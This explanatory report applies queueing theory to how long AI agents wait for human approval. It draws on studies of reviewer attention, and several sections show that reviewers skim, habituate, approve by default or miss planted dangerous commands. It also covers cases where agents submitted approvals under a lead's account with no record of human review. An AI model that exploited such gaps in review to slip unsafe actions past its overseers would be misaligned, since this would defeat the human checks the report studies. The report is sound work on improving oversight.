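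Even with light-tailed jobs, it is possible to improve slightly on first come, first served. *DynaSPLIT* (2026) describes a rule called Nudge, which lets a small job overtake the large job immediately ahead of it, at most once. Nudge doesn't change how fast the tail of waiting times falls, but it makes long waits somewhat rarer.

### Does approval need two parties at once?

Because an approval involves both an agent and a reviewer, a model of joint tasks might seem to fit better than a single person's list. In the networks of Min and colleagues, each person has one task of their own and one joint task with each partner. Under a strict rule, a joint task is done only if it is at the top of both partners' lists; otherwise, the person who picked it does their own task. Under a looser rule, either partner can start the joint task.

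An approval desk with one reviewer is a star, with the reviewer at the centre and an agent on each arm. Under the strict rule, a fully connected group eventually stops doing joint tasks, but a star keeps doing them. Each person on an arm has only one partner, and whenever they finish a task of their own, its replacement gets a new priority, so the joint task soon becomes the top priority on their list. Waits for joint tasks followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, whatever the size of the star.

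The strict rule assumes that both sides have other things to do, but an agent stopped at an approval gate has only the joint task, which it chose by making the request. The timing then depends only on when the reviewer chooses that task, so the model reduces to a single person's task list.

A hierarchy describes this better. *Generalized priority-queue network dynamics* (Cho, Min and colleagues, 2009) simulates people in a chain of command, each with one joint task and one task of their own. When somebody chooses the joint task, everyone below has to do it at the same time. Nobody can interrupt the person at the top, so their waits exactly match those in Barabási's two-task list, with an exponent of 1. A reviewer who decides when to look at requests is in that position, so adding the agents to the model doesn't change how the reviewer's list behaves.

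Some approval prompts reverse the hierarchy. If a prompt takes over the screen until the reviewer answers, the agent chooses the moment and the reviewer has to respond, as with a phone call. This mainly delays the reviewer's own work. In Cho and colleagues' simulations, people lower in the chain usually did the joint tasks promptly, but the mean wait for their own tasks was on the verge of being infinite. Min and colleagues similarly found that, under the looser rule, the person at the centre of a 20-person star had waits for their own tasks with an exponent of about 1, which implies an infinite mean.

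The exponents come from simulations, and Min and colleagues knew of no empirical test of how they depend on the network. For approval, the exponents are probably less useful than the qualitative result that prompts that interrupt the reviewer can shorten agents' waits but move the long tail to the reviewer's other tasks.

### A reviewer who looks in every hour

Every order of review so far assumes that a reviewer is present. Queueing theory has a separate model for a server who is sometimes away, and calls the absences vacations. In the basic version, the reviewer works until no requests are left and then leaves for a time V. If no requests are waiting when they return, they leave again.

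Modiano, in *M/G/1 Queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the mean wait in a few lines. Let R be the average time until the reviewer finishes whatever occupies them when a request arrives, whether that is another review or an absence. The request then also waits for the reviews ahead of it. By Little's law these take ρW on average, so

W = R + ρW, which gives W = R/(1 − ρ)

The reviewer is reviewing for a share ρ of the time and away for the remaining 1 − ρ. With S for the review time and λ for the arrival rate,

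R = λE[S²]/2 + (1 − ρ) × E[V²]/(2E[V])

Dividing by 1 − ρ cancels that factor in the second term:

W = λE[S²]/(2(1 − ρ)) + E[V²]/(2E[V])

The first term is the wait if the reviewer were always present. The second is the wait that absences add, and it doesn't depend on utilisation. If every absence has the same length, the second term is half that length.

If the reviewer at the example desk leaves for an hour whenever the queue is empty, the mean wait rises from 8 minutes to 38. *On the Additional Delay in an M/G/1 Queue with Generalized Vacations* shows that the waiting time is distributed as the sum of the ordinary wait and a separate delay due to absence. Here that delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, so the 95th percentile of the wait rises from 28 minutes to 70, and the 99th from 44 to 86.

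The reviewer's hourly absence therefore makes waits longer without changing how quickly the tail falls. Beyond an hour, the share of requests still waiting falls by 90% every 23 minutes, the same rate as when the reviewer never leaves. A priority list makes the tail fall more slowly.

At a utilisation of 0.8, 24 requests pile up during each absence, and the reviewer needs about four hours to clear them along with the new arrivals, so this reviewer isn't really looking in once an hour. That description better fits a quieter desk with 2.4 requests an hour, where the reviewer clears the queue in about five minutes and leaves again. The ordinary wait there is about 10 seconds, but the mean wait is still 30 minutes. Hiring a second reviewer who looks in at the same times would barely shorten it.

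Irregular absences add more to the mean wait than regular ones with the same average length, because more requests arrive during a long absence than during a short one. If absences are exponentially distributed with a mean of an hour, they add 60 minutes instead of 30. A reviewer who takes nine ten-minute breaks and then one of eight and a half hours is also away for an hour on average, but this pattern adds more than three and a half hours.

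If the lengths of a reviewer's absences follow a power law, so does the wait they add, with an exponent lower by 1. Waits can therefore be heavy-tailed even when the reviewer takes every request in order of arrival. An analyst could identify this cause from a record of when the reviewer was at the desk, but not from the order of decisions.

### Nights and weekends

The formula doesn't apply directly to nights, because a reviewer who finishes at 17:00 leaves even if requests are still waiting. *Two queues with random time-limited polling* (2017) studies a server who stays for a random time regardless of how many customers are waiting. The usual conditions for splitting the queue length into an ordinary part and a part due to absence then fail, but a similar split still holds for the total amount of unfinished work.

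The mean wait is easy to find when the load is light. Suppose agents work around the clock and the reviewer works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. Each week has four absences of 16 hours and one of 64. Their mean is 25.6 hours and their mean square is 1,024, so a request that arrives outside working hours waits

1,024 / (2 × 25.6) = 20 hours

on average. The reviewer is away for 76% of the week, so the mean over all requests is 15.2 hours, even if the desk is almost idle during the day.

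More requests lengthen the mean wait only slightly until the reviewer is fairly busy. At three requests an hour, day and night, reviews take up 42% of the reviewer's working hours. On Monday morning 192 requests are waiting, and clearing them takes about seven hours. The mean wait over the week is about 17 hours. If the organisation cut requests by 90%, the mean would still be 15.4 hours. Faster reviews would help just as little, because most of the wait passes while no reviewer is working.

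This calculation assumes that requests keep coming overnight, but an agent that stops for every decision can add only one request to the morning's backlog. If it stops at 17:30, that request waits fifteen and a half hours and the agent does no work all night.

Agents that work only during office hours avoid most of this, but closing time still affects the longest waits. Suppose the example desk receives its 24 requests an hour only between 9:00 and 17:00, and the reviewer takes the oldest first. When the reviewer leaves at 17:00, an average of 3.2 of the day's 192 requests are still waiting. These wait at least until the next morning, or until Monday if it is Friday. They are 1.7% of all requests, so the 95th percentile wait stays near half an hour, while the 99th rises from 44 minutes to more than 16 hours. The mean wait rises from 8 minutes to about 34. A reviewer who stayed until the queue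 was empty would finish about 8 minutes after 17:00 on average.

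## How long a review takes, and what load does to it

So far, review times at the example desk have been exponentially distributed with a mean of two minutes, regardless of how many requests were waiting. Real reviews range from a glance at a one-line command to an afternoon spent on a pull request, and a reviewer who sees a long queue may read faster or stop reading. The queue grows longer when review times vary more. Reviewers can shorten it by hurrying, but this weakens the oversight that approval is meant to provide.

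### The spread of review times

In terms of the mean review time m and the squared coefficient of variation c² of review times, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from the calculation for batches becomes

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

At the example desk, the mean wait is 4 × (1 + c²) minutes. It would be 4 minutes if every review took exactly two minutes (c² = 0), 8 minutes if review times were exponentially distributed (c² = 1), and 40 minutes if c² were 9.

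A desk reaches a c² of 9 if 36 of every 37 requests are permission prompts that take exactly one minute and the other is a pull request that takes 38 minutes. The mean is still two minutes and the reviewer is still busy 80% of the time. But pull requests take up just over half of the reviewing time, so a new request has a 41% chance of arriving while one is being reviewed. It then waits an average of 19 minutes just for that review to finish. Over all arrivals, the current review has an average of 8 minutes left, compared with 1.6 under exponential reviews. Dividing by 1 − ρ, as in the calculation for absences, gives a mean wait of 8/0.2 = 40 minutes. The 95th percentile of the wait rises from 28 minutes to about 143, and the 99th from 44 to about 226.

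Long reviews cause so much delay because their effect on waiting grows with the square of their length. A review that lasts twice as long delays twice as many new arrivals, each for twice as long. With exponential reviews, the mean wait would reach 40 minutes only if the mean review time rose from 2 minutes to 2.36, which would raise utilisation to 94%. At this desk, the wider spread therefore lengthens the mean wait by the same amount as 18% more work would, although a report of average review times would show no change.

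Radiology gives some idea of how widely review times can vary. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds and a mean of 39 to read scans that software had already tagged as normal. If the times were lognormal, c² would be (39/16)² − 1, or about 5, and the mean wait at the example desk would be 24 minutes. These scans were all of one kind, so review times could easily vary more at a desk that handles both prompts and pull requests.

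### Reviews with a heavy tail

Suppose that the density of review times follows a power law with exponent α. For requests taken in order of arrival, *Waiting time asymptotics in the single server queue* gives the chance of a very long wait as

P(wait > t) ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × P(remaining review time > t)

The remaining review time is the time left in a review at a random moment during it. Long reviews are more likely to be in progress at such a moment, which lowers the exponent from α to α − 1. Waits therefore follow a power law with this lower exponent. A very long wait usually comes from one enormous review rather than several moderately long ones added together.

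The mean wait is infinite if α is 3 or less, because the mean square of the review times is then infinite. The threshold in queueing papers is usually 2, because they use the exponent for the probability that a time exceeds a given value, which is α − 1.

The table shows the example desk with α = 2.5, a shortest review of 40 seconds and a limit at which the reviewer stops, since no real review lasts for ever. The limit makes the mean review time slightly lower than the two minutes it would otherwise be.

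| Longest possible review | Share of reviews that reach the limit | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 850 | 12 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1 in 19,000 | 42 minutes |
| 40 hours | 1 in 216,000 | 101 minutes |
| No limit | none | infinite |

With 192 requests a day, a review would reach the eight-hour limit about once in 100 working days. A month's log would probably contain no such review, so a mean wait estimated from that log would be too low.

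When review times have a heavy tail, reducing the load helps less than it does with exponential reviews. *Human activity modeling and Barabasi's queueing systems* points out that the tail exponent of the waits depends on the review times and doesn't change with lower utilisation. If the example desk received half as many requests, the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) would fall from 4 to 0.67, so very long waits would be six times rarer. With exponential reviews, the same change would make waits of more than 100 minutes about a billion times rarer.

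The heavy tail may also be hard to see. *On the transition from heavy traffic to heavy tails* (2010) examines two approximations for waits in a queue, one exponential and one power-law. At a busy desk whose review times have a power-law tail but a finite variance, waits look exponential up to a fairly sharp threshold and follow the power law only beyond it.

Long reviews are another possible cause of heavy-tailed waits, besides priorities, bursts and absences. A request is delayed by the length of the reviews ahead of it, not the length of its own, so comparing each review's length with the wait before it, as Barabási did with message size and reply time, would miss the effect. An analyst would have to look for groups of requests that waited behind the same long review, whatever their priority.

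### When faster work makes a longer queue

Some long jobs come from mistakes that an earlier review missed. Bartolucci and Vivo's *Queue & AI* compares a team that does every task by hand with one that reviews drafts by an AI. In the second case, a task takes up

T = r + M × R

hours of human time. Here r is the time spent reading the draft, M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 otherwise, and R is the rework that an escaped error causes. Longer reading makes an escape less likely, with diminishing returns.

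In their example, a task done by hand takes an hour on average and varies little, with a c² of 0.10. Reading a draft takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts need rework, which takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The AI route therefore takes only 0.85 hours on average, but its c² is 1.25. Applying the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to both routes shows that AI gives the shorter mean wait only if

(1 + c²_AI)/(1 + c²_hand) < (m_hand/m_AI)² × (1 − λ·m_AI)/(1 − λ·m_hand)

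where m is the mean human time per task and the team can do one hour of work per hour. The right-hand side is the increase in spread that the saving in time can offset. It is larger if the saving is larger, or if the team that works by hand is close to capacity.

The two routes have the same mean wait at about 0.76 tasks an hour. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the AI route shortens the mean task by 9 minutes but raises the mean wait from 33 minutes to 42. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is nearly overloaded, so the AI route cuts the mean wait from 5 hours to about 3.

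The break-even point depends partly on the model's simplifying assumption that rework follows the reading immediately, as one long job. If the rework came back later as a separate job, arriving at random, jobs would wait less under the AI route at about 0.52 tasks an hour or more, although a task that needed rework would wait twice.

The same arithmetic applies when a reviewer hurries. Suppose the reviewer at the example desk cuts the mean review to one minute, but one request in 50 then causes a mistake that takes the same reviewer 40 minutes to repair. The mean time per request falls from 2 minutes to 1.8, but the mean wait rises from 8 minutes to 25. If another team does the repairs, the mean wait instead falls to 40 seconds. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI workflow can look artificially cheap when its errors affect customers, auditors or other teams. Similarly, measuring only the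 approval desk's own queue can make hasty reviews look more efficient than they are.

### Why a busy reviewer might check less

Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer choose how long to read. After a glance, the reviewer judges that a draft has a probability π of containing an error. An escaped error costs K, and κ measures how quickly reading finds errors. Each extra hour of reading delays everything else in the queue, at a cost of θ. Reading is worthwhile until the expected loss it prevents no longer exceeds the cost of the delay, so the best reading time is

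r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

If π is below θ/(κK), the best reading time is zero, so the reviewer approves the draft unread. A longer queue raises θ, which raises this threshold and shortens the best reading time for every draft with π above it.

In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common. Reviews and rework take longer, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. For a draft with a 50% chance of containing an error, the best reading time falls from about 46 minutes to 13.

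This model is theoretical and assumes a reviewer who is neither tired nor careless. Even in the model, greater load does not always reduce checking, because reading time and the harm from delay affect each other. If an error would do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to a tenth for the same θ. A reviewer who followed the formula would therefore still read a request to delete a customer database on a busy day, if they could recognise it at a glance.

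### What reviewers catch

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

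With so many testers, chance can explain only a couple of percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a deleted file, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The study also covers only one company's product, and the company used the result to justify making its classifier the default. Anthropic had cautioned in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the classifier was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

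The decline over a session reflects how many prompts a tester had already seen, not how many were waiting, so habit or fatigue could explain it even without any pressure on the testers. Anthropic gave no reading times, so it is unclear whether the testers who missed the command had read it.

Approval rates are weaker evidence. As the first section noted, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but if 97% of prompts were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The gap between prompts and plans could mean that people think harder about plans, but users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

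People can also turn prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. A request that needs no approval has no oversight delay, so it doesn't appear in the queue.

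### Reading time and unsafe approvals

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that recorded decision times. It asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file.

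Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The first was a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but summarised the combined effect of the steps in one statement.

The last column of the table applies the decision times to a hypothetical desk that receives 80 requests an hour. The calculation uses each median as the mean of an exponential distribution, so it probably underestimates the waits.

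| Interface | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Mean wait at 80 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% | 9 seconds |
| With exact details | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% | 25 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% | 3.9 minutes |
| With combined effect | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.6 minutes |

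Of the four interfaces, the conventional prompt gives by far the shortest queue but lets through the most unsafe actions, so choosing by delay alone would mean choosing the least safe one.

The interfaces that took longer to read also gave more information, so the experiment doesn't show that longer reading by itself prevents mistakes. The fourth interface was faster than the third and had fewer unsafe approvals, which suggests that good presentation can save time without making decisions worse. But after adjustment, the fourth had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory. The volunteers also saw an unsafe action in half of their requests, far more often than most reviewers would, so the 55% is hard to compare with the 86% of Anthropic's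 testers who missed a single dangerous command.

*Computed tomographic colonography* compared radiologists in their ordinary work. Those who spent longer on scans they judged normal detected slightly more polyps. A 16% longer reading time went with a detection rate about 1% higher. The slower radiologists may have been more thorough in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show what happens when one person speeds up.

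### How load changes the pace of work

In hospitals, the speed of service changes with load, although standard queueing formulas assume that it does not depend on how many people are waiting. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* found that a 20% increase in load cut patient transport trips by 30 seconds, and a 10% increase cut heart and chest surgery patients' stays by two days. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that stays at 203 Californian hospitals lengthened as occupancy rose, up to a tipping point beyond which hospitals discharged patients early to make room. A hasty approval is more like an early discharge than like faster transport, because it frees capacity by ending the job sooner.

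Working faster doesn't always cause more mistakes. In *What's in a Queue?*, Kagan (2026) had 100 online workers assemble virtual grocery orders of one to ten items. Allowing for order size, they worked about 20% faster just after a new order had arrived than after a minute without one, with no detectable change in their error rate. Another group, who saw only their current order and got no alerts about new ones, had much the same overall speed and accuracy. Kagan suggests that workers who see the queue offset their bursts of speed by slowing down in quiet periods.

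But a reviewer can approve a request without reading it, whereas a worker who hurries through a ten-item order still has to pick all ten items. A reviewer can also rely on the agent's judgement that the action is sensible. In a laboratory experiment, *Algorithm Reliance* found that people under high load were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice. Following the advice improved their recommendations when the algorithm was good and made them slightly worse when it was not.

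Direct evidence about reviewers of agents' actions is mostly self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of practitioners said they skim permission requests, 21% said they approve them by default, and 34% said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". About 48% said they read requests carefully, but people may overestimate how careful they are. None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varied the number of waiting approval requests and measured both how long reviewers read and what they missed.

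### What a short delay can mean

Barabási's model does not allow for skimming, because every task in it takes the same time. Darwin could leave a letter unanswered, but writing a reply took some effort. A reviewer can approve or reject any request with a click, without reading it, and the log still records a decision. Skimming reduces the total amount of work, while reviewing requests in a different order does not.

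Suppose the reviewer at the example desk averages two minutes per request when there are up to four requests at the desk, including the one under review, and one minute when there are five or more. The mean wait falls from 8 minutes to 2.9. The chance of finding ten or more requests at the desk falls from 11% to less than 0.1%, so long waits nearly disappear.

This would be hard to see in the log, because the mean review time would be 1.8 minutes instead of 2, even though the reviewer makes about 19% of decisions at the hurried pace. A Poisson staffing model that used the logged review time would predict a mean wait of 4.8 minutes, well above the true figure. Hurrying under load makes such a model overestimate the wait, while bursts and long reviews make it underestimate the wait. The model's error can therefore look small at a desk where requests come in bursts, because the reviewer skims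 during each one. If a fault causes the burst, the reviewer skims when the agents are most likely to be doing something wrong.

To tell careful reviewers with time to spare from hasty ones, an organisation needs to measure what they catch, such as the share of planted dangerous requests they block, because delay alone isn't enough. A long delay doesn't show careful reading either. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

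Yu and colleagues conclude that the pull requests probably waited longer in the queue and got less attention once a reviewer opened them. But they did not measure active reading time, and the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Neither smaller changes nor general leniency explains the trend, because the agents' pull requests hardly changed in size and approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, since a reviewer who finds nothing to change has less to write.

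## Measured delays in the review of agents' work

Most published figures on how long agents' work waits for a person come from pull requests, because GitHub makes their timestamps public. The records show when an account opened a pull request and when an account merged or closed it, but not when a reviewer started reading. The delays therefore include time spent waiting, reviewing and making any changes the reviewer asked for.

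### Agents' pull requests

AIDev is a public data set of pull requests by five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed 33,596 of them, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Of the pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that received a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

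The median time to merge over all merged pull requests is under six minutes, but this doesn't show how long the reviewed ones took. Among merged pull requests without a review or comment, 80% were merged within six minutes. Some of these may still have been read carefully. A developer who runs an agent on their own machine can read the change there, open the pull request and merge it a minute later, so GitHub doesn't record the time spent on review. Others may have been merged unread, and the record would look the same. Merges within two minutes of opening, without any recorded review, were about three times as common for agents' pull requests as for human ones.

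The 2.2 hours don't cleanly measure human review either, because Russo's count of reviews and comments includes those by bots and by the author. A pull request that stays open longer also has more time to attract a comment. If a bot commented on every pull request still open after an hour, all those with comments would have taken at least an hour, even if no person had looked at them.

The data are also more than a year old. In the public repositories described in the first section, merges without review had become much rarer by February 2026, so six-minute merges have probably become rarer too.

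Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in the logarithm of the time to merge or closure, even after Russo adjusted for the size of the change, the agent and other recorded differences. For delays of several hours, the typical delay in a repository one standard deviation slower than average was about 2.8 times that in an average repository for agents' pull requests, and 2.2 times for human ones. Some of the longest delays in pooled data may therefore come from slow repositories, regardless of the order in which their maintainers work.

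### Two busy projects

vLLM and SGLang are open-source systems for running language models. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, collected all 33,228 pull requests that the two projects had merged by June 2026. The table gives the time from opening to merge since January 2025.

| Project | Median | 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
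| vLLM | 1.04 days | 16.8 days | 16 |
| SGLang | 0.62 days | 14.3 days | 23 |

These figures combine human and agent work, and the accounts alone don't show which is which. Russo points out that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's own account, so a count of bot accounts misses them. Li and colleagues concluded that people drove the projects' growth because accounts marked as bots opened fewer than 0.2% of the pull requests, but they suggest elsewhere that AI may have written a substantial share.

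In an exponential distribution, the 90th percentile is always ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3, times the median. The oversight delay at the example desk, for instance, has a median of 6.9 minutes and a 90th percentile of 23 minutes. Delays at vLLM and SGLang are spread far too widely to fit a single exponential.

A mixture of easy and hard changes would be enough to produce this. Suppose 70% of vLLM's pull requests are easy and take 0.9 days on average, while the other 30% are hard and take 15.3 days on average. Suppose also that delays within each group are exponential and that reviewers don't rank pull requests by priority. The median of the mixture is then 1.04 days, because most of the quickest half are easy, and the 90th percentile is 16.8 days, because almost all pull requests that slow are hard. A lognormal distribution can also match both values.

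| Distribution with vLLM's median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.9 days |
| Easy and hard changes | 5.2 days | 16.8 days | 52 days |
| Lognormal | 11 days | 16.8 days | about 160 days |

The mixture and the lognormal differ by a factor of three at the 99th percentile, so measuring that percentile would help to choose between them. Another check is to use Little's law to estimate how many open pull requests maintainers will later merge. vLLM has merged an average of 797 pull requests a month since January 2025, or about 26 a day. At any moment, there would be about 140 such pull requests if the mean delay were 5.2 days, and about 290 if it were 11 days.

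Even a very long tail would not be enough to identify the cause of the delays. The power law in the priority-list model also comes from a mixture of fast and slow tasks, but tasks there are slow because they have low priority, whereas those in the example above are slow because they are hard. The ratio of two percentiles does not distinguish between these causes.

### A team that introduced a gate

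*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London fintech start-up where Manji leads a team of three engineers. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and about 84% of them involved agents. The median time from opening to merge was 1.0 hour until late September. It was 21.7 hours in about the last two and a half weeks, after the company began enforcing approval by a second account.

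In the first period, 264 of 391 merges had no approval from anyone but the author, excluding those opened by a bot that updates software packages, so most of the early pull requests never waited for approval. Merges also rose from 45 to 129 a week, a script began to merge pull requests one at a time, the team reorganised its automated tests, and one week included a backlog of 174 merges. Manji therefore treats the longer delay as context and does not attribute it to the gate.

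A delay of 21.7 hours also has to include a night. If the engineers worked eight-hour days, at least 13.7 of those hours fell outside working time, no matter when the agent opened the pull request. This alone doesn't show that the engineers' absence caused the delay, since a reviewer could have passed over the pull request during working hours.

The case is more useful for showing how the time from opening a pull request to merging it can overstate the wait for a person. Opening a pull request did not mean that it was ready for review, so part of the delay was time in which an agent or engineer was still writing code. The measurement can also end too late. On 14 October an engineer gave the final approval for a large change at 17:52, but the required test did not start until 18:06, and the merge followed within a minute, so the measured delay included about fifteen minutes when the change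 was not waiting for a person.

Some pull requests needed more than one approval because GitHub cancelled an approval when somebody changed the code after it. This happened 106 times on 84 pull requests in the last period. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main code. The time to the first approval measures how long the agent waited for a reviewer's first decision, while the time to the last approval also includes the time spent on later changes.

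Sometimes the record contains no human decision to measure. In the last period, agents submitted every approval that Manji's account gave on a colleague's pull request. Of the 263 changes the team merged into its main code from 3 October, again excluding the package bot's, 71 had no other valid approval. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which. GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. The recorded approval time is therefore when an agent sent a command, and the oversight delay is unknown.

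### The 80% figure

In the October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues, agents at Anthropic spent 80% of session time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this as a share of elapsed time. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the figure applies to interactive sessions, which an employee directs. The agents were waiting for a person to give instructions, confirm a result or choose the next step, and approval requests account for only part of that time.

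The 80% figure could include nights. If an agent finishes a task at 18:00 and the employee gives it another at 9:00 the next day, the session has waited fifteen hours although nothing needed approval. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) left out waits longer than 30 minutes when it compared agents' working hours with employees', but it gives this rule only for that comparison. Unless the rule also applied to the 80%, nights and weekends could make up most of that figure.

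The other part of the objection holds with or without the rule. An agent that has finished its task and waits twenty minutes for a new one is not blocked, because it has nothing to do, and faster approvals would not shorten that wait.

Agents can also be inactive for most of a session when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which coding agents built eleven features for a phone app while another agent approved their plans and merged their work. The model was working for 26% of the 14.6 hours. Blahunka counted an agent as idle only when it had ended its turn and was waiting for a message, not when it was waiting for tests, builds or simulator checks. This idle time combines waits for approval with waits for a new task, and the agent that did the analysis estimated that it had put about 10% of the time in the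 wrong category.

Hochstein has a different objection, that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent waiting may matter little if nobody needs its result soon. People also couldn't read everything their agents write. By the study's estimate, reading one week's output from agents in engineering and research would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Employees with that much output have to leave most of it unread or let some agents wait.

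### Quick replies and idle agents

An agent can get most of its answers within seconds and still be idle for most of the day. If an agent runs for Z minutes on average before it needs a person, and then waits R minutes on average for the answer, then

idle share = R / (R + Z)

A share of 80% therefore means the average wait is four times the average run. The median wait could be much shorter, because a few very long waits can raise the average on their own.

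Suppose an agent makes 100 approval requests and runs for two minutes before each. The table shows three sets of delays between request and decision, each of which leaves the agent idle about 80% of the time.

| Delays for the 100 requests | Median | Mean | Idle share | Idle share without delays over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 74 of 10 seconds, 26 of 30 minutes | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 80% | 80% |
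| 99 of 10 seconds, one of 13 hours | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 80% | 8% |

In the last row, the developer answers almost every request immediately, then goes home and leaves one until morning, which accounts for 98% of the waiting time. Excluding long delays lowers the idle share from 80% to 8%, so it matters a great deal whether the 30-minute rule applied to Anthropic's figure. Even knowing that would not be enough to determine the idle share, because the middle row shows that a typical reply could still take ten seconds if a quarter of replies took half an hour.

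Real coding sessions resemble the last row more than the first. In the data from 43 developers described earlier, the mean pause before a developer's next message was 47 minutes, but only a tenth of the pauses exceeded 20 minutes. The other nine-tenths contributed at most 18 minutes to the mean, so the longest tenth made up at least 60% of the total pause time and averaged at least 4.8 hours. However, these were pauses between a developer's messages, not response times for approval requests.

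The same effect distorts averages over time. If someone checks the agent in the last row at a random moment and finds it waiting, it is almost certainly waiting on the overnight request. The delay averages 8 minutes over all requests but 12.7 hours over the moments when the agent is waiting. Both averages are correct, but the second gives far more weight to long delays. A dashboard that checks every minute which agents are waiting, and for how long, does the same, while a log with one line per request counts each delay once.

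The idle share also doesn't show whether there was a queue. In the closed loop from the section on arrivals, each agent runs for ten minutes and then stops for a review that takes two minutes. With 25 agents and one reviewer who is always busy, each request takes 40 minutes and the agents are idle 80% of the time. A single agent whose developer is away for 40 minutes after every run is also idle 80% of the time. A second reviewer would cut the delay for the 25 agents to about 15 minutes, but would help the single agent only if that reviewer were present when the developer was away.

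### Unfinished, abandoned and automatic decisions

The slowest requests are the most likely to be missing from a data set. In AIDev, the last recorded merge or closure came less than four hours after the last pull request opened, so a pull request from the final afternoon could appear as finished only if it took a few hours at most. In repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, 4.5% of those pull requests had no recorded merge or closure. If all of these would have been among the slowest 10%, the 90th percentile for all pull requests is at about the 94th percentile of the finished ones.

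Statisticians call such incomplete delays censored, meaning that an analyst knows only their minimum length. Censoring could have distorted Russo's comparison of agent and human pull requests. The human records date from June 2026, so slow human pull requests had eleven more months to finish than slow agent ones. Without an adjustment, people's work would have looked slower partly because more of its long delays were complete. Russo therefore ignored everything that happened to the human pull requests after the agents' data ended.

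The standard way to include censored delays is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which comes from medical statistics. At each delay tᵢ after which somebody decided a request, let nᵢ be the number of requests that had lasted at least that long and dᵢ the number decided at that point. Then

P(delay > t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ up to t

Suppose three requests were decided after one, three and ten hours, and a fourth had been open for five hours when the log ended. If the fourth request is left out, one in three requests waited more than five hours. The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts the fourth among the requests still waiting at one hour and at three, so its estimate of that share is (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/3), or one in two.

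The method works only if the reason a decision is missing is unrelated to how much longer the request would have waited. That assumption is reasonable when a log ends, but not when people abandon requests. A developer who closes a session without answering its last prompt has probably decided that the work no longer matters, and the prompt might otherwise have waited for days. Li and colleagues' figures exclude all pull requests that projects closed without merging, so the changes that maintainers cared about least may be missing.

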